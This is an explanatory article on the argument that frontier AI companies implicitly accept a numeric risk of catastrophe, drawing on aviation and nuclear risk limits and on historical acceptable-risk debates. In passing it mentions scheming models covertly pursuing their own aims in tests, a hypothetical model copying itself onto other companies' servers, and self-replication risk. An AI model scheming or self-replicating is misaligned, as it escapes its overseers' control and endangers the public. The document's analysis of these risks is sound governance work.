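# The implicit risk tolerance argument for stating numeric AI risk limits

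## Risk, limits and the decisions at issue

In AI governance, the implicit risk tolerance argument concerns whether companies should state, as a number, how much risk of catastrophe they will accept from frontier models. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Catastrophe here means mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI systems, or human extinction. Nobody can show that the chance of such an outcome is zero. According to the argument, a company that trains or releases a frontier model anyway has accepted some level of risk, and declining to name a limit hides that choice but does not avoid it. Most of the terms needed to assess this claim come from industries that have used numeric limits for decades.

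### The decisions

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that much of the danger could come from a few decisions inside AI companies, such as whether to start a final large training run and whether to deploy the finished model. The US standards agency NIST calls these go/no-go decisions.

A company first trains the model, committing a very large amount of computing to a system whose abilities it can forecast only roughly. Once the model exists, someone may steal it, or it may behave in ways its makers did not intend. The company may then use the model internally to write code or run experiments, often before anyone outside has seen it. Filters that screen the public's requests do nothing at this stage because the public is not yet using the model. When the company releases the model, it can offer it to a few partners, sell access to everyone through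 its own servers, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Once the weights are published, anybody can copy and alter the model, and the company cannot take it back.

At each of these points the company can go ahead or hold back. Holding back can mean waiting, adding protections and testing again, releasing to fewer people, or dropping the model.

### Probability of what, and over how long?

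Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the probability of a harm together with its severity, while in everyday speech it often means only the probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to the engineers' meaning, which comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard. The paper contrasts it with the definition in ISO 31000, a general standard for managing organisations, where risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives and can include good outcomes. The safety meaning suits the present question better. Benefits matter a great deal to how much risk is worth taking, but as Koessler and colleagues point out, they are usually considered when choosing the limit rather than when measuring the risk.

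A probability of harm is nearly useless without a specified outcome and time period. "A 1% risk from AI" could mean a 1% chance that AI contributes to a thousand deaths this year, or a 1% chance that it ever causes human extinction. Calling the outcome "catastrophic" is not specific enough, because definitions of the word vary widely. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to airplane makers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a catastrophic failure as one that kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) cites as a comparison, starts the category at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Human extinction would be many orders of magnitude worse than either threshold.

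The period and the unit matter just as much. Suppose, for illustration, that every release of a frontier model carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing mass death, and the releases were independent. If the probability per release is p, the chance of at least one such disaster in n releases is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Unit and period | Releases | Chance of mass death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
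| One company releasing four models a year, for a year | 4 | about 1 in 250 |
| Five such companies, for a year | 20 | about 1 in 50 |
| Five such companies, for ten years | 200 | about 18% |

All four rows describe the same models, so a company could quote the top row and a critic the bottom one without disagreeing. A figure can also cover either only the risk that one decision adds (marginal risk) or the total risk, whoever causes it (absolute risk).

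Probabilities of AI catastrophe are credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Someone with a credence of 0.01 in a harm is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the only black ball at random from an urn of 100 balls. Some philosophers allow a credence to be imprecise, represented by a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

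### Estimates, limits, capability thresholds and safeguards

People often run together four things that do different jobs. An invented case helps to pull them apart.

A company has trained a model that is very good at biology and must decide whether to release it. Its analysts judge that there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that, in the year after release, the model will help somebody carry out an attack that kills more than 100,000 people. This is a *risk estimate*, a judgment of how likely a stated harm is. It can be right or wrong, and the analysts should revise it as they get better evidence.

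The company's board has decided not to release anything for which that chance is above 1 in 10,000. This figure is a *risk limit*, the highest probability of a stated harm at which a decision-maker will still go ahead. Other writers call it a risk threshold, a risk tolerance or a tolerability limit. The limit is a decision about what to accept, so no discovery about pathogens could show it to be false. People can still call it reckless or timid, but they will have to argue about values and benefits as well as biology.

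The estimate is above the limit, so the company adds *safeguards*, measures that make the harm less likely or less severe. These might be a filter that blocks certain questions and identity checks on users who want laboratory help. The analysts then lower their estimate of the chance to 1 in 20,000. The company should compare its limit with the *residual risk*, the risk left after all safeguards are in place, which in this example is now low enough for the model to pass.

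A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which a company must add safeguards. The company might have written down in advance that any model able to talk a biology student through making a known pathogen needs the filter. Such thresholds are attractive in large part because testers can check for that ability without estimating the probability of an attack. But ability is only a proxy for risk. The same model is more dangerous with its weights on the open internet than behind a filter, and a test of its biology skills doesn't measure how many people want to misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI companies, similarly says that crossing such a threshold does not guarantee harm, and that deciding whether to go ahead must also involve considering how well the safeguards work and how well society could cope.

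A company can derive a capability threshold from a risk limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that it first set the limit, then build a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to a harm. The company can then use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. A threshold chosen without a limit may or may not keep the risk at a level anybody would accept, and an outsider could not distinguish it from one derived from a limit just by comparing the two.

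A company that calls its residual risk "low" has stated an estimate in words, but not a limit. A company that reports only that its model is below a capability threshold has stated neither an estimate of the risk nor a limit on it.

### Two numeric limits

US rules for large airplanes require that any catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable". FAA guidance counts a failure as catastrophic if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing. When a manufacturer uses numbers to show that it meets the rule, the FAA takes "extremely improbable" to mean an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight-hour. The limit rises a hundredfold at each lower level of severity, to roughly one in ten million per flight-hour for "hazardous" failures, which may kill a small number of people, and one in 100,000 for "major" failures, which may cause injuries.

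The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how regulators derived the figure of one in a billion. They took the rate of accidents, attributed about a tenth of them to the airplane's own systems, and got roughly four systems-caused accidents per 10 million flight-hours. To improve on that, they set an objective of less than one per 10 million. They then assumed that a typical large airplane has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing one in 10 million by 100 gives one in a billion for each condition.

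The limit of 1 in a billion therefore applies per failure condition as well as per flight hour. With all 100 conditions exactly at the limit, the chance of a fatal accident caused by the airplane's systems is 1 in 10 million per hour. Over a life of 60,000 flight hours, the same standard allows a chance of about 1 in 170.

The FAA treats its numeric risk limit as a guideline, and a design that meets it has "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" in its favour. To get an airplane approved, the manufacturer must also show that no single failure leads to a catastrophic condition and justify the data and assumptions behind its calculations.

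The UK's nuclear figures are in a different unit, one person's risk of death in a year. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, gives two boundaries for members of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 a year is broadly acceptable, and anything in between is tolerable. The three bands come from an earlier report by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 1988), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE wrote it because the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station had recommended that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk.

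Koessler and colleagues quote the two nuclear figures as rates per plant-year, which is not quite right. ONR adds up the risk to a person from all the facilities on a site, so the same figures apply to a site with four reactors as to a site with one.

The bands have no legal status. The law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even when the risk is already "tolerable". That duty continues below the lower boundary of 1 in 1,000,000, although inspectors may stop pressing for improvements at that point. ONR also warns its inspectors not to haggle over refinements to a calculation that would only bring an estimate under a target, since they don't make the plant safer. It wants inspectors to use the figures as approximate guidelines and to take a pessimistic view when a plant only just meets one.

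ONR's consultation draft of a new edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps both figures but renames the lower one a "regulatory focus level", to make clear that it is guidance for inspectors and not a target for operators. The draft also has an upper figure of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents at a site that kill 100 people or more, so here too the figure is lower for a more serious harm. ONR (2026) planned to publish the final version by the end of the year, and to update the framework once a government panel on the tolerability of nuclear risk had reported.

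### What the companies promised

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework explaining when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", and how it would stay below that point. The companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds. They were to publish the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. By February 2025, the government had added more signatories to the list in *Frontier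 AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

"Intolerable" is a word used to set risk limits, and it closely resembles the terms used in the British nuclear bands. But the commitments did not require companies to state a number. Koessler and colleagues report that the text let companies define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model.

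Most developers based their thresholds on capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in late 2023, and by June 2025 more than a dozen developers had one. The Frontier Model Forum surveyed the frameworks of its six members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and found that all of them used capability thresholds, under slightly different names. The frameworks also test whether a model that has crossed a capability threshold is safe enough to train further or deploy once safeguards are in place. That test concerns residual risk, so a numeric limit would go there. The companies state the test in words instead. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

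The Forum's explanation is that estimates of frontier AI risk are still mostly qualitative, and that the numbers that exist often come from consulting experts, whereas a nuclear engineer could use historical failure rates. Participants at a workshop that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute held at the French summit raised similar difficulties. According to the organisers' account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, they pointed out that frontier systems are new, change constantly and have no single use, which makes the risk hard to estimate. Others countered that the nuclear industry had also been new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

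## The argument, premise by premise

People who make the implicit risk tolerance argument can accept that the risk from a frontier model is hard to estimate, because their claim is about the limit on that risk. The full argument is as follows.

1. No developer can bring the probability of catastrophe to zero.
2. To go ahead knowing this is to accept that probability.
3. Anyone who would refuse to go ahead at some higher probability has a limit.
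4. That limit can be expressed as a number.
5. An unstated limit governs decisions just as a stated one does, but outsiders cannot examine it.
6. So a developer who declines to state the limit hides the choice and does not avoid it.

### Who makes the argument

The steps are spread across several works that make rather different claims. Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk", which covers only premises 1 and 2.

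In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe that no AI developer explicitly sets a risk tolerance of the kind other dangerous industries use. Developers therefore "implicitly define their risk tolerance" when they choose their safeguards, and most outsiders cannot tell what it is. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) repeat the point in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which covers twelve companies. In their notes on Google DeepMind, they write that a company without a stated tolerance "nonetheless will operate with one".

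Collman, Rogero and Brewer draw a different inference from the same lack of stated limits in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, though pieces in the series represent only their authors' views. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or a plan to quantify the estimates. But they mainly object that the companies are too confident. A company that guards only against the dangers on its list is assuming that all other dangers are small enough to ignore. That assumption is an implied *estimate* of risk, whereas Campos and colleagues describe an implied *limit*.

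Both inferences rest on the same inequality. If a developer with risk estimate r and risk limit L goes ahead, and acts consistently, then r ≤ L. An observer who believes the company privately expects a high risk will conclude that its limit is high, while one who believes it would stop at any serious risk will conclude that its estimate is low, and may argue, as Collman and colleagues do, that nobody is entitled to an estimate that low. The decision alone is consistent with both conclusions. To show which is right, the company would have to answer two questions that Collman and colleagues ask separately: what is the chance that the planned approach causes the catastrophe, and what is the highest risk, after all mitigations, at which the company would still continue?

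### Why the probability is never zero

The first premise is true but trivial. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that a person crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. Wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He guesses that the chance of catastrophe from crossing a street is greater than 10⁻³⁰, and nobody stays indoors because of it. If a new AI model had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, he writes, it would hardly be worth worrying about.

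The claim that the probability is "not zero" applies to pocket calculators as well as to frontier models. An interesting conclusion also requires the probability to be large enough to matter, and showing that takes evidence about AI, which the argument's premises don't supply.

There is a more practical version of the premise in safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that their systems are safe, describes the usual order of work. Engineers try to eliminate each hazard and, failing that, to reduce it, and then regulators, users and developers have to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate. The paper's example is a result from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, which used a training method called deliberative alignment to cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%.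 The developer may then be accepting whatever is left. (Those percentages describe how often models misbehaved in tests, so they are not probabilities of catastrophe.)

A risk can be zero without anyone knowing it. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and judged this very unlikely, but their report, dated 1946, ended by calling for further work. It is now clear that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but Häggström stresses that the people in charge did not know this when they went ahead. The risk they accepted depended on their credence at the time, which was above zero. He sees an eerie similarity in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources on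 its own, and added that further research was needed.

For this argument, then, premise 1 is best read as the claim that no developer knows enough to rule out catastrophe.

### Incurring a risk and accepting it

A developer *incurs* a risk, for itself and for others, whenever its actions create one, even if nobody at the developer has noticed. It *accepts* a risk when it believes its actions have some probability of causing harm and goes ahead anyway. Premise 2 is about accepting risk, so it is false for any developer that lacks that belief.

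A developer that has never considered catastrophe may be exposing the world to a serious risk, but it hasn't accepted that risk. It would be odd to say such a developer tolerates mass death, and more accurate to call it negligent. None of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments can claim this kind of ignorance in general, because they promised to publish documents about severe risks. OpenAI's framework even uses the language of premise 2. In the passage Stelling and colleagues quote, the company's leadership is responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks".

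Ignorance of a particular danger is more common. Meta's framework of February 2025 counted a catastrophic scenario only if the company could identify a causal pathway to it. If a pathway existed that nobody at Meta had thought of, Meta incurred that risk without considering it. However, a company can know that its list of dangers is incomplete without knowing which ones are missing, and can accept their combined risk. Collman and colleagues suggest that it could even estimate that risk numerically, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe by routes it has not anticipated.

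Anthropic's framework of March 2025 is a clearer case of acceptance. Anthropic said it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but did not yet understand the capability well enough to include it in its commitments. It kept developing models, and so accepted the risk without estimating it, which premise 2 allows.

What about a developer who thinks the probability is exactly zero? If it is sincere, it accepts no risk, however wrong it is, and critics should go after its estimate. But a credence of exactly zero is a strange thing to have. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is

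P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

so if P(H) starts at zero it stays there, whatever E turns out to be. A developer with zero credence in an AI catastrophe could watch its model copy itself onto other companies' servers and be no more worried than before. Most people who say "zero" would presumably be worried, which means that they had a small positive credence all along and were rounding it down. The AI company Cohere went less far than this when it left autonomy and self-replication risks out of its framework. It argued that studies of how likely they were had immature methods and lacked clear threat models. Weak evidence for a danger is a reason for a low credence, perhaps, but it cannot justify a credence of zero.

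A developer that would refuse any risk it recognised has a numeric limit of zero. Once it grants premise 1, it can't release anything within that limit. If it releases a model anyway, either it failed to recognise the risk or its limit was never zero. Companies that promise to release only "safe" models don't usually mean models with no risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk", which implies a limit above zero.

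"Accept" can also mislead about who has accepted the risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers. An AI company asks few or none of the eight billion people it may be endangering, so they bear a risk that only the company has accepted. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk from AI that *society* is willing to accept, and think that regulators should ideally set it through a democratic process, as the FAA sets the limit for airplanes. A company's behaviour can show at most how much risk the company will tolerate, not how much society will.

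### From one decision to a limit

Suppose a company believes a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to mass death, and it releases the model. Its limit for that release is then at least 1 in 10,000, but the decision doesn't show whether it is 1 in 9,000 or 1 in 10. An upper bound has to come from a refusal, because each further release would show only that the limit is no lower than the risk the company believed in at the time. If the same company held back a comparable model at 1 in 100, its limit would lie between the two figures.

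The bound also depends on the risk the company believed it was taking. If the company thought the risk was 1 in 10,000 but it was really 1 in 100, the release still shows only that the company would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, even though the risk it took was a hundred times larger.

Premise 3 tries to get from a lower bound to a limit by asking what the developer *would* do. Häggström, writing just before OpenAI released GPT-5, reasons that a 10⁻³⁰ chance of the model ending civilisation would be fine and that some much higher chance would not be, so there must be a line somewhere in between. The reasoning can be made exact. Hold the benefits of the release fixed, and imagine asking the developer whether it would go ahead at every probability of catastrophe from 0 to 1. There is a single dividing point if

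- the answer is yes near the bottom and no near the top,
- the answer never switches back from no to yes as the risk rises, and
- every probability gets a yes or a no.

Almost everyone meets the first condition, and a developer who broke the second would be behaving very oddly. The third is much more doubtful. A board might accept a risk of 1 in a million, refuse 1 in 10, and not know what it would do at 1 in 1,000. It would still have a limit in a loose sense, because there are risks it would refuse, but its dispositions would only narrow that limit to a range and wouldn't pick out a single number.

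Häggström himself, for example, declines to give his own figure for an acceptable probability of extinction. He says only that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. That leaves a range of about 29 orders of magnitude. He considers one in a million, which would mean 8,000 deaths on average if everyone alive were at stake. He calls this "an awful lot of corpses" for one product, but he doesn't treat the calculation as decisive because he distrusts multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Readers cannot tell whether he has a precise limit that he keeps private or has none.

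The condition that the benefits stay fixed matters too. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working at OpenAI, said that his own limit, which he called his "Faust parameter", might be as high as 0.02. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explains it as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He would presumably accept a much lower risk for a slightly better coding assistant. Häggström presents the 2% as the risk of extinction below which Aaronson would not halt AI development, which is a different bargain. Each limit applies to a particular trade, so a company that makes many kinds of trade may have many limits.

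Aaronson's 2% was a limit on acceptable risk, but some readers took it for an estimate of how likely the catastrophe was. When another writer asked why he thought the risk was so low, Aaronson pointed out that he had never given an estimate. He then gave one that happened to match his limit, putting the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at about 2%.

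Accepting a risk once is also different from having a *standing* limit, which applies to every decision of the same kind. Häggström notes that if a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and each new model from every other company. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of survival would drop below one half at the 35th release. Someone could accept a 2% risk once without accepting this cumulative risk.

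The same problem comes up within a single release, because a model can be dangerous in several ways. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, and that criteria for accepting the total are "often absent or left implicit". The difference between absent and implicit is crucial for premise 3. If a company has criteria for the total but hasn't written them down, it has an implicit limit. If nobody at the company has thought about the total, the company has taken it on by accepting each risk separately, and there is no limit on the total to uncover.

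### Getting a number out of the safeguards

Campos and colleagues would ideally express a risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a limit on the probability of a described scenario. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

A company's safeguards could imply a numeric risk limit even if the company never wrote one down. A risk model links three quantities: how capable the AI model is on some dangerous task, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk the company tolerates. Given that risk model, any two of them determine the third.

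Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's rule lets it sell a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen if a filter stops 99% of attempts to misuse it. An outside analyst estimates that 200 people a year would try, that two of them would get past the filter, and that each of those two would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing mass death. The rule therefore allows a risk of about 1 in 5,000 a year. The company has never stated that figure, but anyone who accepts the analyst's assumptions can calculate it.

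Another analyst might assume that 2,000 people would try, and would get 1 in 500 from the same rule. So the implied number depends partly on the safeguards and partly on the analyst's assumptions. It is also the risk that the rule allows, which need not be the most the company would knowingly accept. If the company never did the calculation, it might be appalled to learn that it has been running a risk of 1 in 5,000, and its limit could well be lower.

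Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards against the worst risks exist, so in practice developers often have to take the safeguards as given. This further complicates the argument, though they don't present it that way. A company that uses every protection available is left with whatever risk remains, rather than a level it chose as comfortable. If the company understands this and goes ahead, it has accepted that residual risk, but we can infer little from its safeguards about how much more it would have accepted.

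A rough number is still useful. Collman and colleagues argue that even an order-of-magnitude guess is far more informative than no estimate, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 2% or a 0.2% chance. Their point is about estimates, but it also applies to limits. A board that could say only "somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000" would still have told the public a great deal.

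### Does an unstated limit work like a stated one?

Premise 5 makes two claims, and the one about outsiders is easy to support. Very few people make the final decisions. Anthropic's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, left the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If those two people had a limit in mind, nobody else could check whether a given release was within it. Decisions to use a new model inside the company are even harder to examine, because far less is known about how companies make them than about public releases, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

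The claim that an unstated limit governs decisions "just as a stated one does" is weaker, and the argument's own supporters give reasons to doubt it. Campos and colleagues warn that without a well-defined tolerance, risk can keep rising as models improve and safeguards fall behind. Stelling and colleagues want explicit tolerances partly because they make any weakening of standards visible. In their example, one version of Google DeepMind's framework set a capability threshold for a model that sped up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. The next version kept "substantially" but dropped the figure. Readers could see that the threshold had become vaguer because they could compare it with the earlier number.

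This drift shows that unstated limits do not always behave like stated ones. The two seem to work the same way in a single decision, since somebody still has to say yes or no. Over a series of decisions, though, an unstated limit can move without anyone noticing, including the people who hold it. This strengthens the case for writing a limit down, but it also makes it less likely that there was one fixed limit to write down.

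The word "hides" in the conclusion need not mean deliberate concealment. Collman and colleagues do suspect a motive. They expect that an honest estimate of the total risk would put off investors and lead policymakers to ask whether the companies should be allowed to continue. But the public would know just as little if a board had never discussed the matter.

### Three conclusions of different strength

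People who use the argument may be drawing any of three conclusions. The most modest is that *a company that goes ahead has accepted some risk*. This needs only premises 1 and 2, and it holds for any developer that knows it cannot rule out catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues' remark commits them only to this conclusion. The usual challenge is about how much risk the company has accepted. A company may say that its rivals would build the same model anyway, so it has accepted only the risk that its own decision adds.

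A stronger conclusion is that *the decision implies a definite number*, as phrases like "implicitly define their risk tolerance" suggest. This conclusion depends on premises 3 and 4, including the doubtful assumption that the developer has an answer at every probability. Philosophers who deny that a choice must reflect a single probability object to this step, as do those who think a credence can reasonably be imprecise. An outsider can try to avoid the problem by calculating the break-even probability, at which going ahead and holding back have equal expected value, but must then value both the benefits and the catastrophe.

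The boldest conclusion is that *the company should publish the number*. This does not follow from the six steps, which end with the claim that silence hides a choice, because people are entitled to hide some choices. The case for publication needs a further claim about values or consequences, perhaps that people exposed to a risk have a right to know how much of it somebody has accepted for them, or that companies decide better when others can check. Campos and colleagues rely on a claim about consequences, saying that in the absence of regulation, documented tolerances would bring more transparency and more rigorous risk management. Collman and colleagues want the numbers made public, or at least shown in closed sessions to auditors and regulators with the power to halt dangerous work, and someone who accepts every numbered premise could still prefer the closed sessions.

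## Earlier versions of the argument in debates on acceptable risk

Engineers and economists inferred people's risk limits from their behaviour long before anyone applied the method to an AI company. Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the best-known attempt in *Science* in 1969. Starr wanted a rule for how much risk a country should accept from a large technology such as nuclear power. He thought the public had already shown how much it would accept by living with cars, aircraft and power stations for decades, so he looked at how many people these technologies killed and how much they were worth.

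### Starr's curves

Starr assumed that national accident records were good enough to show consistent patterns in the deaths people tolerate, and that the preferences behind those patterns would last long enough to predict future ones. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes both assumptions from his paper. He estimated the risk of death and the benefit in dollars for a handful of activities, plotted one against the other, and drew separate curves for voluntary and involuntary risks.

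Chauncey Starr concluded from his curves of risk against benefit that the public will accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit. An activity worth twice as much could therefore be eight times as deadly and still be acceptable. If he was right, a regulator could calculate the limit for a new technology without asking the public about it.

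Otway and Cohen refitted the curves to Starr's own data and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit. The involuntary curve rested on four points, and Starr had placed one of them (natural hazards) arbitrarily because it had no benefit. In a fit to the other three points, risk rose with roughly the sixth power of benefit. The two new curves crossed, so they were not separated by a constant factor of 1,000.

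The cube law also relied on miners' wages, which were higher where accidents were more common. But only a little of a miner's pay is for danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as basic pay, the relationship became linear instead of cubic. The dollar estimates of benefits were just as sensitive to assumptions. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much national income would disappear without it, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the industry's output. They claimed only that a reasonable change of assumption could move a data point a long way, not that their figure was the right one.

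People who cited Starr often left out the caveats he had attached to his results. But better data would not have fixed everything, because people decide based on how dangerous they think an activity is, which accident records don't measure. They also decide for reasons other than danger. As driving became safer, car travel grew, and Starr treated this growth as a social judgment about risk. Otway and Cohen point out that while car travel grew about sevenfold, Americans' disposable income grew about fourfold, so perhaps more people could afford cars.

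### The implied value of a life

Economists use similar reasoning to put a price on preventing a death. Suppose a county pays $2 million for a crash barrier that should prevent one death, and rejects a $10 million footbridge that should also prevent one. If preventing deaths is the only benefit of either project, the county values preventing a death at $2 million or more, but less than $10 million, even if its councillors believe that life is priceless.

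Now suppose the county also turns down a $500,000 pedestrian crossing that should prevent one death. Its decisions would then imply that preventing a death is worth both at least $2 million and less than $500,000. No single value fits all three decisions, so the county has no implied value of a life to discover.

The evidence suggests that real societies behave like this county. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compiled published economic analyses of 587 ways to reduce the chance of premature death in the United States. Because the analyses used different methods, the team revised the estimates where it could to fit common definitions, then compared the net cost of each intervention per year of life saved.

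| Type of intervention | Median cost per year of life saved |
| --- | --- |
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All | $42,000 |

Some interventions saved more money than they cost, and others cost more than $10 billion per year of life.

These figures are costs, and a cost implies a value for life only if somebody pays it or refuses to. A government can sensibly decline to spend $10 billion to save one year of life. Showing inconsistency requires one case of paying for an expensive way to save lives and another of refusing a cheaper one. The National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), a US think tank, gives an example of the first in its summary of follow-up work on 185 interventions. The United States was spending $2.8 million a year to control radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, which saved at most one life per decade. That is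 at least $28 million per life, or $5.4 million per year of life, well over 100 times the median in the table. The country had very probably not paid for every cheaper way of saving lives.

Some of the spread may be deliberate, because people may dread radiation more than car crashes. Much of it probably arises because nobody chose a value for the whole country, so a hospital and a pollution regulator each made their own decisions with their own budgets. The same could happen inside an AI company if one team sets the safeguards against biological attacks and another sets those against hacking. An analyst who calculated an implied limit from each team's safeguards could get two very different figures, and it would be wrong to treat either as the company's limit.

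### Options, not risks

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that people accept options, not risks. Each option comes with costs, benefits and dangers, and whoever chooses it takes all of them together. The danger in the chosen option is therefore not "acceptable" in itself, and it might become unacceptable if a better option appeared. This objection would apply even to someone whose choices were perfectly consistent. The same five authors had written *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

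Suppose a disease kills 30% of untreated patients, and the only cure is an operation that kills 2%. One patient has the operation. A year later, another patient refuses it because he can take a pill that works just as well and kills 1 in 1,000. The two patients may feel the same about death, so the first patient's choice doesn't show that either would accept a 2% risk when a safer treatment is available.

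Starr's argument has the same problem, because the death rate from driving partly reflects what alternatives people have. Someone with no other way to get to work has not declared that death rate acceptable. Fischhoff (1994), in an article also called *Acceptable Risk*, extended the criticism to "de minimis" risk, the idea that some risks are too small to worry about whatever the technology. He argued that judging a risk requires considering its benefits and the views of everyone exposed to it.

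A defender of limits can reply that a limit may depend on the alternatives. If survival is all that matters to the two patients, the first would accept the operation at any death rate below 30%, and the second at any rate below 1 in 1,000. Both have limits, and anyone who knows the alternatives can state them. The objection therefore defeats the bare figure "2%" but not "up to 30%, if the only alternative is no treatment". Similarly, an AI company that could release a model after three more months of testing should set a lower limit for releasing it today than if its only alternative were to scrap the model.

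Koessler and colleagues want whoever sets a risk threshold to consider the cost of further safeguards. They also want the threshold to inform the final decision without determining it.

People can always think of a condition that would loosen a conditional limit. William Saunders worked on OpenAI's alignment teams when the company was drafting its framework for dangerous models. The first draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model at the "Critical" risk level, which included the ability to create a new pathogen that could kill millions. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders recalls that a senior executive asked him, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to deploy such a model. Fischhoff and colleagues would presumably have thought this a fair question, since the alternative to deploying it might be even worse. Saunders and several others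 argued for a commitment not to release such models unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that commitment.

Saunders would ideally want proof that the risk is acceptably low, however useful the model is. He doubts that anyone will understand AI well enough to provide it, so he expects companies to have to weigh risks against benefits. He would then want a wide margin, with benefits perhaps ten times the risks, because the calculations could easily be wrong.

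### Compton's three in a million

The closest thing to a historical limit on extinction risk comes from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in *American Weekly* with Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), Compton reportedly told her that he had decided not to go ahead with the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would mean roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

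If the story is true, Compton fixed a limit and then compared an estimate with it, which is what advocates of numeric limits want AI companies to do. But the estimate is very unlikely to have come from a calculation. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found no probability in the project's 1946 report on the danger, and nothing from which to derive one. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a key figure in the theoretical work, about the estimate through a colleague. Bethe suggested that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large".

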